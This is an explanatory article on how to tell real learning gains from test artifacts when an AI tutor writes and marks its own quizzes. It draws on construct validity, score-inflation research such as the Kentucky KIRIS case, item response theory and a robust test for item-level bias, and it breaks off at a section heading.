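# Measuring real learning when one AI both teaches and tests

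## What counts as a real gain in ability?

An AI tutor is a program that explains a subject, sets exercises and responds to the learner's answers. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Suppose a tutor is teaching fractions to a ten-year-old. Before the first lesson, it gives the child a 20-question quiz, and the child gets 10 right. After two weeks of lessons, the tutor writes and marks a second quiz. The child gets 16 right, and the tutor reports that the child has improved at fractions.

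The child may well have improved, but the second quiz could also have been easier than the first or repeated numbers and pictures from the lessons, or the tutor could have marked it more generously. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes through tests, has methods for telling these explanations apart, though test developers designed most of them for exams written by someone other than the teacher.

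The tutor in the example does three jobs and could do a fourth:

- Teaching. If the same model will later write the quiz, its lessons may lean towards the kinds of problem it tends to write, even when nobody has instructed it to teach to the test.
- Writing the items. (An item is a single test question or task.) New items can borrow the wording or the diagrams of the lessons, so that a child recognises the answer without working it out.
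- Marking. The tutor might accept a vague explanation because the child used the tutor's own phrases.
- Simulating test-takers. To compare two quizzes, a developer has to know how hard each item is, and the usual way to find out is to try the items on real learners. A model can answer in the role of imaginary learners instead. If it misjudges what children find hard, two quizzes will look equally difficult when they are not, and the mismatch will turn up later as a gain or a loss.

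Each of these can distort the result on its own, so a school that brings in a human marker has dealt only with the marking. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, argued that scores from a generative model need more supporting evidence than scores from older marking software. The older software combines features of a text that experts chose to match the marking scheme. When a language model is given only the scheme and an answer, nobody can inspect how it reaches a score, and its scores may also be inconsistent.

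Impact is the effect of the teaching on the child's knowledge of fractions, which should show on any sound fractions test. An artifact is a score difference that comes from the test or the marking.

### Construct validity and its two threats

A construct is an ability or knowledge that a tester wants to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge of fractions. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked on test standards in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl recount this history in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which made the term standard.

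Psychologists at first treated construct validity as one type of validity among several. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that it includes the others, because whether a test covers the right content and whether it predicts anything useful both bear on what its scores mean. He also held that validity is a property of the scores' meaning, not of the test itself, since scores depend on the person and the setting as well as the items. The same fractions quiz might therefore fairly reflect the ability of a child from another school who has never met the tutor, but overstate the ability of the tutor's own pupil.

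Messick named two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. Suppose every item on the second quiz looks like 2/7 + 3/7. A child who has learned to add the top numbers and copy the bottom one will get full marks. That child has learned something, but much less than "fractions", and may still believe that 1/8 is larger than 1/6 because eight is larger than six. No item on the quiz would reveal this mistake.

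Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores, up or down, that has nothing to do with the construct. If a question about three quarters of 24 is buried in a long paragraph about a wholesaler's discounts, some children who can do the arithmetic will get it wrong because they cannot follow the paragraph. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty and gave undue reading demands as an example. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when an item contains stray clues, or when some people already know the material. Messick's example is a sight-reading test in music where a performer happens to have practised the piece beforehand. Similarly, the fractions tutor might use a pizza to show that 3/8 and 1/4 together make 5/8, then ask in the quiz how much of a pizza two friends have eaten if one had 3/8 and the other 1/4. A child who remembers "five eighths" gets the mark without adding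 the fractions.

Irrelevant easiness is the obvious worry when one system both teaches and tests, because it helps only the children who took the lessons. Underrepresentation may be harder to notice. If a tutor's lessons leave out comparing fractions, its quiz may well leave it out too, and the child then loses no marks for the omission. Messick thought both threats were present in all assessments, so the practical question is how large they are.

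People can also reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had made it part of a broader construct they called mathematical power. The same problem arises if the tutor has taught children to draw bars to represent fractions and the quiz gives credit for drawing them. The extra marks are an artifact under one definition of the construct and impact under another. It seems safest to define the construct before anyone sees the scores.

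### From one quiz to a wider claim

A child's 16 right answers on Tuesday don't by themselves show that the child has improved at fractions. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed laying out the steps from the answers to that conclusion as an argument, so that each step can be checked. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise these steps as four inferences in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

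Scoring turns what the child wrote into a number, and assumes that the marks are right. Generalisation goes from the score on these 20 items to the score the child would get across all similar items. It fails if the 20 are unusually easy, or unusually close to the lessons. Extrapolation goes from quiz items of that kind to fractions in real life, such as halving a recipe that calls for 3/4 of a cup. The last link is a decision, perhaps to move the child on to decimals. Different people are often responsible for different links when the examiner is human, but with the tutor, one model marks the answers, chooses the items and quite possibly recommends moving on. A single blind spot in that model can therefore weaken several links at once.

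One useful way to test the chain is to ask whether a student could meet the standard by some plausible route without having the competence. *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)* (Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe, 2026), which is concerned with students who hand in work done partly by AI, advises course designers to ask this about their own assessments. The question also applies to the tutor's quiz, where a student might get answers right by adding the tops and copying the bottom, or by remembering the pizza. Woodworth and colleagues admit that arguments of this kind rest on professional judgement and can become circular, and that people dispute how much evidence is enough. Circularity is a clear danger if the tutor also vouches that its own quiz covers the subject.

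The main professional guidance on this is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). It sorts validity evidence into five categories: test content, the processes people use to reach their answers, the internal structure of the test, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The example has no evidence about relations to other variables, because nobody has measured the child's skill with fractions in any other way.

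The latest published edition of the Standards dates from 2014 and stands until a new one appears. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, its writers identified a tension between proprietary scoring algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. But Casabianca and colleagues note that it came out when automated marking was only just entering the mainstream, and that it takes up the subject in three places. A revision is in progress, and the three organisations announced the committee responsible in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). AERA and NCME devoted a session of the 2026 annual meeting to major proposed changes in the chapters on topics such as test development and scoring. In June 2026 NCME's *President’s Message* gave early autumn as the expected time for public comment. NCME's August message still described the revision as current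 work, with a webinar on the revised text being planned.

### A gain compared with what?

The tutor's report rests on a comparison of before and after: 10 right answers, then 16. Children also learn fractions at school, get used to the format of a quiz, and have good and bad days. Parents tend to look for a tutor after a bad patch, when scores would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. So a gain due to teaching has to be a difference between two scores at the same moment:

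gain = score after the teaching − score the same child would have had without it

No one can observe the second score, because each child either took the lessons or did not. Researchers therefore compare groups. Suppose a school randomly assigns 200 children, half to the tutor and half to their usual routine. Both groups average 10 on the first quiz. On the second, the taught children average 16 and the untaught children 12. The taught children gained 6 items, but only 4 of those came from the lessons. The other 2 would have come without the tutor, whether from school, practice or an easier quiz.

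Drawing lots does not tell anyone what the 4 items consist of, however. Only the taught children saw the pizza. A randomised trial removes the influences that act on both groups alike, but familiarity with the tutor's material acts on one group only, and it ends up inside the estimated effect:

difference between groups = impact + artifact + chance

To find out how much of the lead is artifact, the school needs more evidence, most naturally from an independent test written by people or systems that had no part in the teaching. If the taught group leads by only 1.5 items on a 20-item quiz from an outside author, some of the original 4-item lead was probably artifact. The whole 2.5-item difference may not be, since the outside quiz may miss things that the tutor taught well.

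The word "score" doesn't specify the conditions in which the child takes the quiz, and these also have to be chosen. At least four different things are called a gain.

What a child can do with an AI tutor available to give hints is separate from what the child can do alone once the tutor is removed, and one can improve without the other. Woodworth and colleagues hold that anyone who treats assisted and unassisted scores as equivalent must argue for this rather than assume it. A study by Riedl and Weidmann, reviewed by Peh and colleagues, supports this caution. It estimated people's ability alone and their ability with AI, and found the second to be a distinct trait. This doesn't necessarily mean that a tool erodes unaided skill. The same review cites research through the 1980s in which using calculators alongside ordinary teaching did not harm pencil-and-paper skills, except among fourth-graders.

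Retention is the ability that remains after a delay, such as a month without lessons. An advantage on an immediate test can disappear by then. Peh and colleagues report that in experiments with open-book exams, students who had the book scored higher at first than those without it, but the two groups did not differ on a delayed test.

Transfer is success on tasks unlike those in the lessons, and it comes in degrees. After lessons that teach fractions with pizzas, a test might first change only the numbers, then use a number line instead of a pizza, then ask for the chance of drawing a red marble without mentioning fractions. One transfer task is weak evidence, whether the student succeeds or fails. Research on performance assessment, where people carry out whole tasks instead of choosing answers, found that success on one task only weakly predicts success on another, so a dependable score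 takes many tasks.

None of the four is the real gain in every case. An employer whose staff will always have an AI at hand may care mostly about assisted work. But a parent told that a child has improved at fractions will probably assume the child can do them alone, will still be able to next month, and can solve problems the tutor never set. An end-of-lesson quiz with hints available isn't evidence of any of these.

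### A model of single answers

Counting right answers treats all items alike, although 12 out of 20 on a hard quiz may show more knowledge than 16 on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the ability of the person and the properties of the item. The two-parameter version is

logit(p) = a(θ − b)

Here p is the probability that a given person answers a given item correctly. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The person's ability is θ (theta), usually measured on a scale where some reference group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on the same scale at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines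 how steeply the chance of a correct answer climbs as ability rises past b.

Suppose a child with θ = −0.5, somewhat below average, attempts an item with b = 0.5 and a = 1.2. The logit is a(θ − b) = 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. Converting it to a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23, so the child has slightly less than one chance in four of answering correctly.

If the lessons raise the child's ability by one unit, to θ = 0.5, the difference θ − b becomes 0 and p becomes 0.5. The lessons could instead leave ability unchanged but make this item one unit easier for this child, because it is the pizza problem again. Then b in effect falls to −0.5, which gives the same difference and the same p. The model contains ability and difficulty only as a difference, so the answer to one item cannot show which of them changed. Separating the two requires the pattern of answers across many items, including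 some whose difficulty the lessons could not have changed.

The model also assumes local independence, meaning that among children of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. Five questions about the same pizza violate that assumption, because a child may get all five right just by remembering the lesson. An analyst who counts them as five separate pieces of evidence will be too confident in the result.

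An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Analysts usually look for DIF between groups such as native and non-native speakers, and Messick described group differences in irrelevant difficulty as their main target. With an AI tutor, the groups to compare are taught and untaught learners. The pizza item would show DIF if the tutor's pupils got it right more often than untaught children who were equally good at fractions. Distinguishing DIF from impact requires care, though, when the lessons may have affected every item. Comparing scores on the first and second quizzes also requires equating, which adjusts for differences in difficulty between the quizzes, often using anchor items that appear on both.

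Trials of teaching usually report results as an effect size, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If scores in the invented school have an SD of 5 items on both quizzes, the taught children's lead of 4 items on the tutor's own quiz is an effect of 0.8 SD, and their lead of 1.5 items on the outside quiz is 0.3 SD, though the children and lessons are the same and only the quiz's author differs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught child would score higher than about 79% of the untaught children on the tutor's quiz and about 62% on the outside quiz.

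## Why do learners do better on tests written by their teacher?

In the invented school, the taught children led by 0.8 SD on the tutor's quiz and by 0.3 SD on an outside one. Real gaps between two such tests are usually smaller but tend to run in the same direction. A teaching programme tends to look better when the people behind it also write the test. Education researchers were measuring this difference long before AI tutors existed. It can arise without any cheating, in at least four ways.

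### How the lessons get into the test

The simplest reason is that the learners have already met the tested content. Tes' *The EEF view* gives the example of a vocabulary programme whose evaluators test the words it taught. The taught children have met those words and many of the other children haven't, so a large effect is likely even if the taught children's vocabulary has hardly grown beyond the list. Or suppose the tutor covers fractions with different denominators in March, the school covers them in May, and the quiz is in April. The tutor's pupils will be ahead, and they will have learned something. But their lead mostly shows that they have had the lesson, not that the tutor teaches the topic better than the school will.

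Lessons and tests can also share wording and format. Daniel Koretz, who studies school testing at Harvard, uses the word "coaching" for preparation that focuses on narrow, often incidental features of a test. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes a test-preparation book that advised students to memorise common Pythagorean triples, whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles such as 3, 4 and 5. A student who does this can answer many exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem without knowing how to find the third side when the other two are 4 and 7. A fractions tutor could accidentally have the same effect. If its addition problems always end with "how many slices altogether?", children may learn that the phrase means "add".

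Omission works differently, because every mark can be deserved. Koretz describes a test as a bundle of performance elements. Each has a test weight (how much the score depends on it) and an inference weight (how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw). If the gain on the construct is a weighted average too, the overstatement is

score gain − construct gain = sum over elements of (test weight − inference weight) × gain on the element

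Suppose that adding fractions, comparing them, multiplying them and solving word problems matter equally, so each has an inference weight of 0.25. The lessons raise success at adding by 40 percentage points and leave the rest unchanged, so knowledge of fractions as a whole rises by 10 points. If 80% of the quiz is adding, the score rises by 32 points. The extra 22 points arise entirely because adding makes up 80% of the quiz instead of 25%. Koretz uses the term "reallocation" for shifting teaching effort towards heavily tested material. Reallocation inflates the total without misstating performance on any single element, whereas coaching can make the result for a single element misleading.

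The last way is to select items that respond to the teaching. Suppose the lessons give taught children an advantage of 30 percentage points on 20 draft items and 10 points on another 20. The average advantage is 20 points, but a developer who keeps only the more responsive items will report 30. Halpin and Gilbert argue that researchers may favour such items deliberately or incidentally, an argument Gilbert and Soland (2026) take up in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*. Someone who knows the lessons well can pick these items without trial data.

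Of these causes, shared wording is probably the one an AI tutor strengthens most. A teacher who writes an exam in June has forgotten many of the phrases used in March, and may borrow questions from a textbook or a colleague. A language model can produce the lesson and the quiz from one prompt, with the lesson text still in its input. Even in a fresh session, the same model is likely to reuse the same contexts, numbers and order of steps. Omission may also get worse, because whatever a model tends to leave out will be missing for every child who uses it, whereas thirty teachers would probably leave out somewhat different things.

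Exposure can also become more exact, since the tutor may have a record of every exercise a child has done and draw the quiz from it. Selection depends on the product, because a quiz written on the spot leaves no time to try items out, but a company with answers from a hundred thousand pupils could automatically keep the items on which its own pupils improve. All of this is inferred from how such systems work. The best measurements of the gap come from ordinary teaching programmes.

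### How large is the gap?

Cheung and Slavin's 2016 review (abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*) covered 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent measures, in small trials as in large ones, and in published studies as in unpublished ones. These features may well occur together, because an inventor trying out a new programme on a few classes is likely to use a home-made test. So the test may not account for all of the doubling.

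Wolf and Harbatkin dealt with this problem more directly in 2023, using 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research. According to EdCentral, they sorted the measures into four categories:

- broad independent tests, which cover achievement in a whole subject
- narrow independent tests, which cover specific parts of a subject
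- tests by the developer of the programme
- tests by the researchers who ran the study.

Wolf and Harbatkin still found larger effects on non-independent tests after controlling for study quality and programme type. Gilbert and Soland estimated a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 SD between researcher-made and independent tests within the same study. This is more informative than a comparison across studies because both results come from the same trial of the same programme.

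Gilbert and Soland's own analysis found a smaller gap. They collected 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials, in countries from Liberia to the Netherlands. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on researcher-made ones. The plausible range for that difference was 0.08 to 0.22 SD. Few trials supplied data from both kinds of test, so the figure mostly compares different programmes. Differences in the effect from one test item to another explained only about 15% of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained.

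Tests can also be divided by whether the comparison group was studying the tested content, as Slavin and Madden (2009) did in *Measures Inherent to Treatments*. They called a measure treatment-inherent if it covered material taught only to the experimental group, and treatment-independent if both groups' teaching gave the material equal emphasis. The treatment-inherent measures produced much larger effects in all their reading and mathematics comparisons. At the time, the What Works Clearinghouse averaged the two kinds of result together, while the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, another collection of reviews, left the treatment-inherent ones out. Slavin and Madden recommended excluding them or at least reporting them separately.

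A 2020 analysis by Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, also in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's list, found substantially larger average effects when a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned the study. A company that reports its AI tutor's results on the tutor's own quizzes has both advantages, because it runs the study and its product supplies the test.

### Score inflation and the Kentucky case

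In American schools, the state has often set the test and teachers have adjusted their lessons to fit it. Researchers call the result score inflation, meaning that scores rise by more than the knowledge they are supposed to represent. E. F. Lindquist, who helped to develop standardised achievement tests, warned in 1951 that if rewards and penalties follow from a widely used test, the behaviour it measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. The first study to identify score inflation appeared in 1991. Koretz notes that teachers in the district studied felt strong pressure to raise scores but did not face the tangible sanctions that later became common.

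The best-known example is from Kentucky. In 1992 the state introduced a test called the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) to track progress towards a 20-year goal of bringing every student up to "proficient" (Education Week, 2001). Depending on the scores, teachers could earn millions of dollars in bonuses statewide, and schools could face sanctions such as outside intervention (Education Week, 1998).

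In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of the improvement was real. A sample of Kentucky students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no direct consequences for their schools. KIRIS was meant to measure similar skills, so a real improvement in reading should have raised scores on both. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS and fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state gains "bogus" at a policy forum that Cech (2008) covered in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*.

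*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers, who credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. This seems fairly strong evidence, since teachers had good reason to prefer the explanation that students had learned more.

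The state continued to report gains in all content areas, the largest of them in reading and mathematics, according to White (1997) in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*. By 1998 the legislature had replaced the test. But Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. Some disputed whether excluding some students with disabilities had produced the increase, and a follow-up analysis concluded that the increase was as large as first reported, according to Hoff (1999) in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. So the comparison casts serious doubt on the early KIRIS gains, but it doesn't show that six years of reform did nothing to improve reading.

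The state had built KIRIS around its own standards, so a poor match with the curriculum does not explain the inflation. In an interview with the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Koretz gave two reasons why such alignment offers little protection against inflation. Even a well-aligned test is a small sample from a large domain, so teachers can still neglect plenty of important material. Tests are also predictable from year to year in content, format and style, and closer alignment can make them more so. Koretz quoted Audrey Qualls, who held that real gains require students to cope with "unfamiliar particulars".

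*Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps) disputes that high stakes inflate scores, calling the evidence "less than abundant" and objecting that the 1991 study did not identify its district or tests. Much more data is available now, and it suggests a modest but persistent gap between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared results from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. An earlier study of 26 states had put the difference at 0.08 SD for 2003 to 2005. State and NAEP trends were also strongly correlated, at between 0.74 and 0.83 after correction for measurement error, so state tests do measure a good deal of real change. Some of the 0.05 SD may not be inflation either, as reardon and colleagues point out, because the tests do not cover exactly the same skills.

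Pressure to raise scores has also led to real learning. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, reviewed research on No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that required states to hold schools to account for test results. One study they cite found that the law raised elementary mathematics achievement by around a quarter of a standard deviation on NAEP, a national exam separate from the states' own tests. The review also found ample evidence that schools spent class time on practice tests and on strategies for particular types of question. The same policy can therefore produce both real learning and inflated scores, and a rise in state scores alone cannot show how much of the gain is learning. Ho and Polikoff advise checking gains on state tests against lower-stakes exams such as NAEP.

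An AI tutor that writes its own quiz can inflate scores more easily than a teacher who has to predict what next year's test will look like. The tutor's scores may also be used both to show what a child should study next and to persuade schools to buy the product. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* describes a similar conflict in state testing, where officials use the same tests to measure students and to judge their teachers. Design features that make the scores reliable for measuring students also give teachers opportunities to coach.

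### Can an independent test be too independent?

An outside test can be a poor check on a home-made one if it is under-aligned, meaning that it contains too little of what the lessons taught to detect an effect. Suppose the invented school replaces the tutor's quiz with a general mathematics test of 40 items, only four of them on fractions. On the quiz, the taught children led by 4 items out of 20, or 20 percentage points. If all of that lead was real and carries over in full to the fractions items, they will lead by 0.8 of an item on the new test. With a standard deviation of 8 items, the effect falls from 0.8 SD to 0.1 SD, even though the original result contained no artifact.

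An effect that small is hard to detect. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, put the typical effect at 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones. In trials commissioned by the main public funders in England and the United States, the median 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.24 SD wide. With an estimate of 0.10, an interval that wide runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the trial can't establish that the programme helped. Sims and colleagues conclude that researchers should more often use narrower tests, closely matched to what the teaching is meant to change.

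Sims and colleagues give the example of a trial of interleaving, which means mixing different types of mathematics problem instead of doing them in blocks. Rohrer and colleagues assigned 54 classes to mixed or blocked worksheets for four months. An unannounced test a month later covered exactly the content of the worksheets, and the interleaved classes scored 0.83 SD higher. Sims and colleagues accept that a different test could have given a substantially different figure. They think this matters little for finding out whether interleaving helps, because the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. However, the size matters a great deal to a school deciding which of two programmes to buy.

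This is a good argument for aligned tests, but it does not apply easily to AI tutors. Both groups in the interleaving trial used the researchers' worksheets, so familiarity with the material probably gave neither group an obvious advantage. In a trial that compares an AI tutor with ordinary lessons, usually only the tutored group has seen the tutor's material. A test that closely matches that material will still make the effect larger and easier to distinguish from zero, but some of the effect may reflect familiarity with the material rather than better learning.

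The under-alignment objection also limits what a gap between two tests can show. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, note that even meaningful gains carry over only partly from one test to another, because the tests support somewhat different conclusions. They consider a simple comparison of trends useful only when the disparity is very large. Kentucky's early reading scores probably meet that condition, since they rose sharply on one test and slipped on the other, but an average gap of 0.14 SD, or even 0.3 SD, does not. Part of such a gap presumably comes from over-alignment of the home-made tests and part from under-alignment of the independent ones, and the averages don't show how much comes from each.

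### Two fractions items

A test of what the lessons taught is legitimate and usually necessary. The trouble starts when success depends on having attended those particular lessons. Suppose that in the pizza lesson the tutor exchanged the quarter for two eighths and called this "trading slices". Its quiz might include either of these items:

- A jug contains 2/3 of a litre of juice. Sam pours in another 1/6 of a litre. How much juice is in the jug now?
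- Ana has 3/8 of a pizza and gets another 1/4. How many slices does she trade for?

The jug item is aligned with the lesson, since both require finding a common denominator. But a child who learned that skill from a textbook can answer the item equally well, and a child who remembers only the pizza cannot. The trading item is over-aligned, because a child who can easily work out that Ana has 5/8 of a pizza may have no idea what "trade" means here, while one of the tutor's pupils can write "two" from memory. Rewording the item to ask how many eighths make a quarter would remove the private vocabulary, and changing the numbers would stop pupils from answering from memory.

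Checking items one at a time can miss an over-aligned quiz, however. Twenty fair versions of the jug item would still make an over-aligned quiz if the tutor reported the result as knowledge of fractions. To support that claim, the quiz would also need questions on whether 1/8 is larger than 1/6, on multiplying fractions, and on whatever else the claim includes, even if the lessons didn't cover them. Otherwise the tutor should claim only that the child has improved at adding fractions with different denominators.

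## Can answers to individual questions reveal what was really learned?

If the lessons in the invented school made children better at adding fractions, the taught children should do better than the others on both the jug item and the trading item. If the lessons mostly taught them the phrase "trading slices", they should have a big lead on the trading item and hardly any on the jug item. The total score adds these leads together, so it can be the same in both cases, and only the answers to individual items can show the difference.

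*Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) presents a statistical method that separates two effects of lessons on test scores. Impact is a change in the ability the test measures. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a change in performance on particular questions that the change in ability doesn't explain. Only impact carries over to a test of the same ability with entirely different questions.

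A developer who finds DIF between groups such as men and women can remove the item before the exam is used. But DIF caused by teaching appears only after the teaching is over, when dropping items would look a lot like choosing the result. Researchers therefore need a way to estimate impact with the bad items still in the data.

The older methods are a poor fit for this. Most of them check items one at a time against a set of anchor items, which the analyst assumes are free of DIF. Halpin and Gilbert warn that the choice of anchors can change even the direction of the estimated impact, and that these methods can fail badly when more than a fifth of the items favour the same group. A quiz written by the tutor could easily exceed that share. An analyst can also test whether any of the items has DIF, but the result is of little use for judging the total. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026),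 a review of methods, notes that effects in opposite directions may offset one another, while smaller effects in the same direction may accumulate.

### An effect for each item

The two-parameter IRT model comes in two common forms. In logit(p) = a(θ − b), the letter b stands for an item's difficulty. Halpin and Gilbert use

logit(p) = aθ + b

where b is the item's intercept, or easiness, so a higher b means an easier item. Multiplying the difficulty by −a gives the intercept. An item with discrimination a = 1.2 and difficulty 0.5 therefore has an intercept of −0.6, and both forms give the same chance of a correct answer.

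The analyst fits this model twice, once to the untaught children (group 0) and once to the taught children (group 1), and each time sets the group's own average ability to 0 and its SD to 1. That seems to throw the gain away. But if the taught children are better at fractions, an average taught child will still get more items right than an average untaught child. A model that puts both of them at 0 can fit those answers only by giving the items higher intercepts in the taught group. Dividing the rise by the item's discrimination converts it back into units of ability:

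δi = (bi1 − bi0)/ai0

Here δi (delta) is the effect on item i, in standard deviations of the untaught group's ability. The item's intercepts are bi1 for the taught children and bi0 for the untaught children, and ai0 is its discrimination among the untaught.

Suppose the item with a = 1.2 has an intercept of −0.6 among untaught children, so an average untaught child has a 35% chance of answering correctly. A real gain of 0.2 SD raises the intercept among taught children by 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, to −0.36. An average taught child then has a 41% chance, and δ = 0.24/1.2 = 0.2. If the tutor had also rehearsed the item, the intercept might rise by 1.08 instead, to 0.48. The chance would then be 62%, and δ = 1.08/1.2 = 0.9.

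When the lessons change only ability, δ is the same for every item, but the gain in the percentage of correct answers varies with the item's difficulty. On an item that 92% of average untaught children get right, a gain of 0.2 SD adds less than two percentage points. Halpin and Gilbert therefore compare values of δ rather than raw percentages.

In *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling*, Halpin (2024) later divided by an average of both groups' discriminations, so the result does not depend on which group is the reference. Test developers use much the same algebra to link different forms of an exam.

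### The plain mean and the robust estimate

Take a quiz of ten items and a true impact of 0.2 SD. The tutor has rehearsed three of the items, which show δ = 0.9, and the other seven show 0.2. The plain mean is

(7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9)/10 = 0.41

or about twice the true impact. Halpin and Gilbert call this the naive estimate, since it is right only if no item has DIF or the DIF happens to cancel out. It corresponds to the usual practice of comparing average scores.

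Their alternative is a weighted mean in which items far from the rest count for little or nothing. The weight of an item depends on u, the distance between its δ and the current estimate:

weight = (1 − (u/k)²)² if u is between −k and k, otherwise 0

If the analyst accepts a 5% risk of discarding a good item, the cut-off k is 1.96 times the standard error of the item's δ. With a standard error of 0.12 for every item, k would be about 0.235. The median, 0.2, is a reasonable starting estimate. The seven unrehearsed items have exactly this value, so they get full weight. The rehearsed items are 0.7 away, beyond the cut-off, so they get no weight. The new estimate is 0.2, and another round of weighting would not change it. In real data, chance scatters the item effects. An item at 0.3 would keep about two thirds of its weight, so the robust estimate would be near 0.2 but not exactly 0.2.

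A calculation that starts from 0.9 stays there because it treats the seven good items as outliers. Halpin and Gilbert therefore try several starting values. The solution at 0.2 is then selected because seven items fit it and only three fit 0.9. They add that finding more than one solution is itself a useful sign of differential item functioning (DIF).

Δ is the plain mean minus the robust estimate, here 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21 SD. Halpin and Gilbert's Delta test divides Δ by its standard error. With a standard error of 0.08, the result is about 2.6, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst would conclude that the reported gain depends too much on which items were on the quiz.

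Significant DIF need not overturn a result. Halpin compared 371 male and 360 female physics students on the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic Newtonian physics. Some items, including one about a spaceship after its engine cuts out, exaggerated the men's lead, but it only fell from 1.00 SD by the plain mean to 0.88 SD by the robust estimate.

### When most of the items are affected

Halpin and Gilbert prove that, as the number of children grows, the robust estimate approaches the most common value among the item effects. The estimate is therefore right as long as the items without DIF, which all share the true value, outnumber any set of items that share the same wrong value. In the worst case, where every affected item is wrong by the same amount, fewer than half of the items can have DIF for the estimate to be right. If each affected item is wrong by a different amount, two items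 without DIF are enough in theory.

If the tutor had rehearsed seven of the ten quiz items instead of three, the plain mean would be 0.69 and the robust estimate 0.9, even further from the true 0.2. The Delta test could still be significant, but Δ would be −0.21, wrongly suggesting that the plain mean is too low. Halpin and Gilbert caution that the sign of Δ doesn't show the direction of the error unless there is some other reason to believe that most items are clean. There probably would be if an outside examiner wrote the quiz and happened to reuse a few of the tutor's problems, but there might not be if the tutor wrote the whole quiz from its own lessons.

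They simulated both kinds of failure with 16 items and 500 people in each group. In the first, "wash-out", a test includes items unrelated to the lessons. The true impact was 0.4 SD, but some items showed no effect. The rates in the last column come from 500 simulated trials per row, and the first two estimates are the values expected in a very large sample.

| Items showing no effect | Plain mean | Robust estimate | Delta test significant |
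|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 or 0.40 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0 | 53% |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0 | 21% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 6% |

The Delta test works best when about half the items are affected, which is also when the robust estimate is least trustworthy. With all 16 affected, the true impact is still 0.4 SD, but both estimates are 0 and the test gives a warning no more often than when nothing is wrong. Halpin and Gilbert call the absence of a warning correct because the effects do not vary between items. That is true, but a school relying on the result would conclude that the lessons had no effect.

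The other simulation, "pre-exposure", is closer to the worry about AI tutors. The lessons produced no real learning but made some items easier for the taught group, by 0.2 to 1 SD. The robust estimate was closer to the true value of zero than the plain mean until about half of the items were affected. Beyond that, the pattern roughly reversed. Because these effects varied from item to item, the robust estimate could in theory succeed with only two unaffected items, but that requires standard errors much smaller than the differences between the items, and 500 people per group were far too few.

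Sample size is a practical obstacle even in easier cases. In further simulations with 20 items, some off by 0.5 SD, Halpin found that a trial needs about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. When fewer than about a quarter of the items had DIF, a conventional method that tests items one by one had more power, so he recommends the robust method mainly when more items than that have it. The invented school has only 100 children in each group, and a single family with a tutor has no groups to compare.

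### An artifact that is the same on every item

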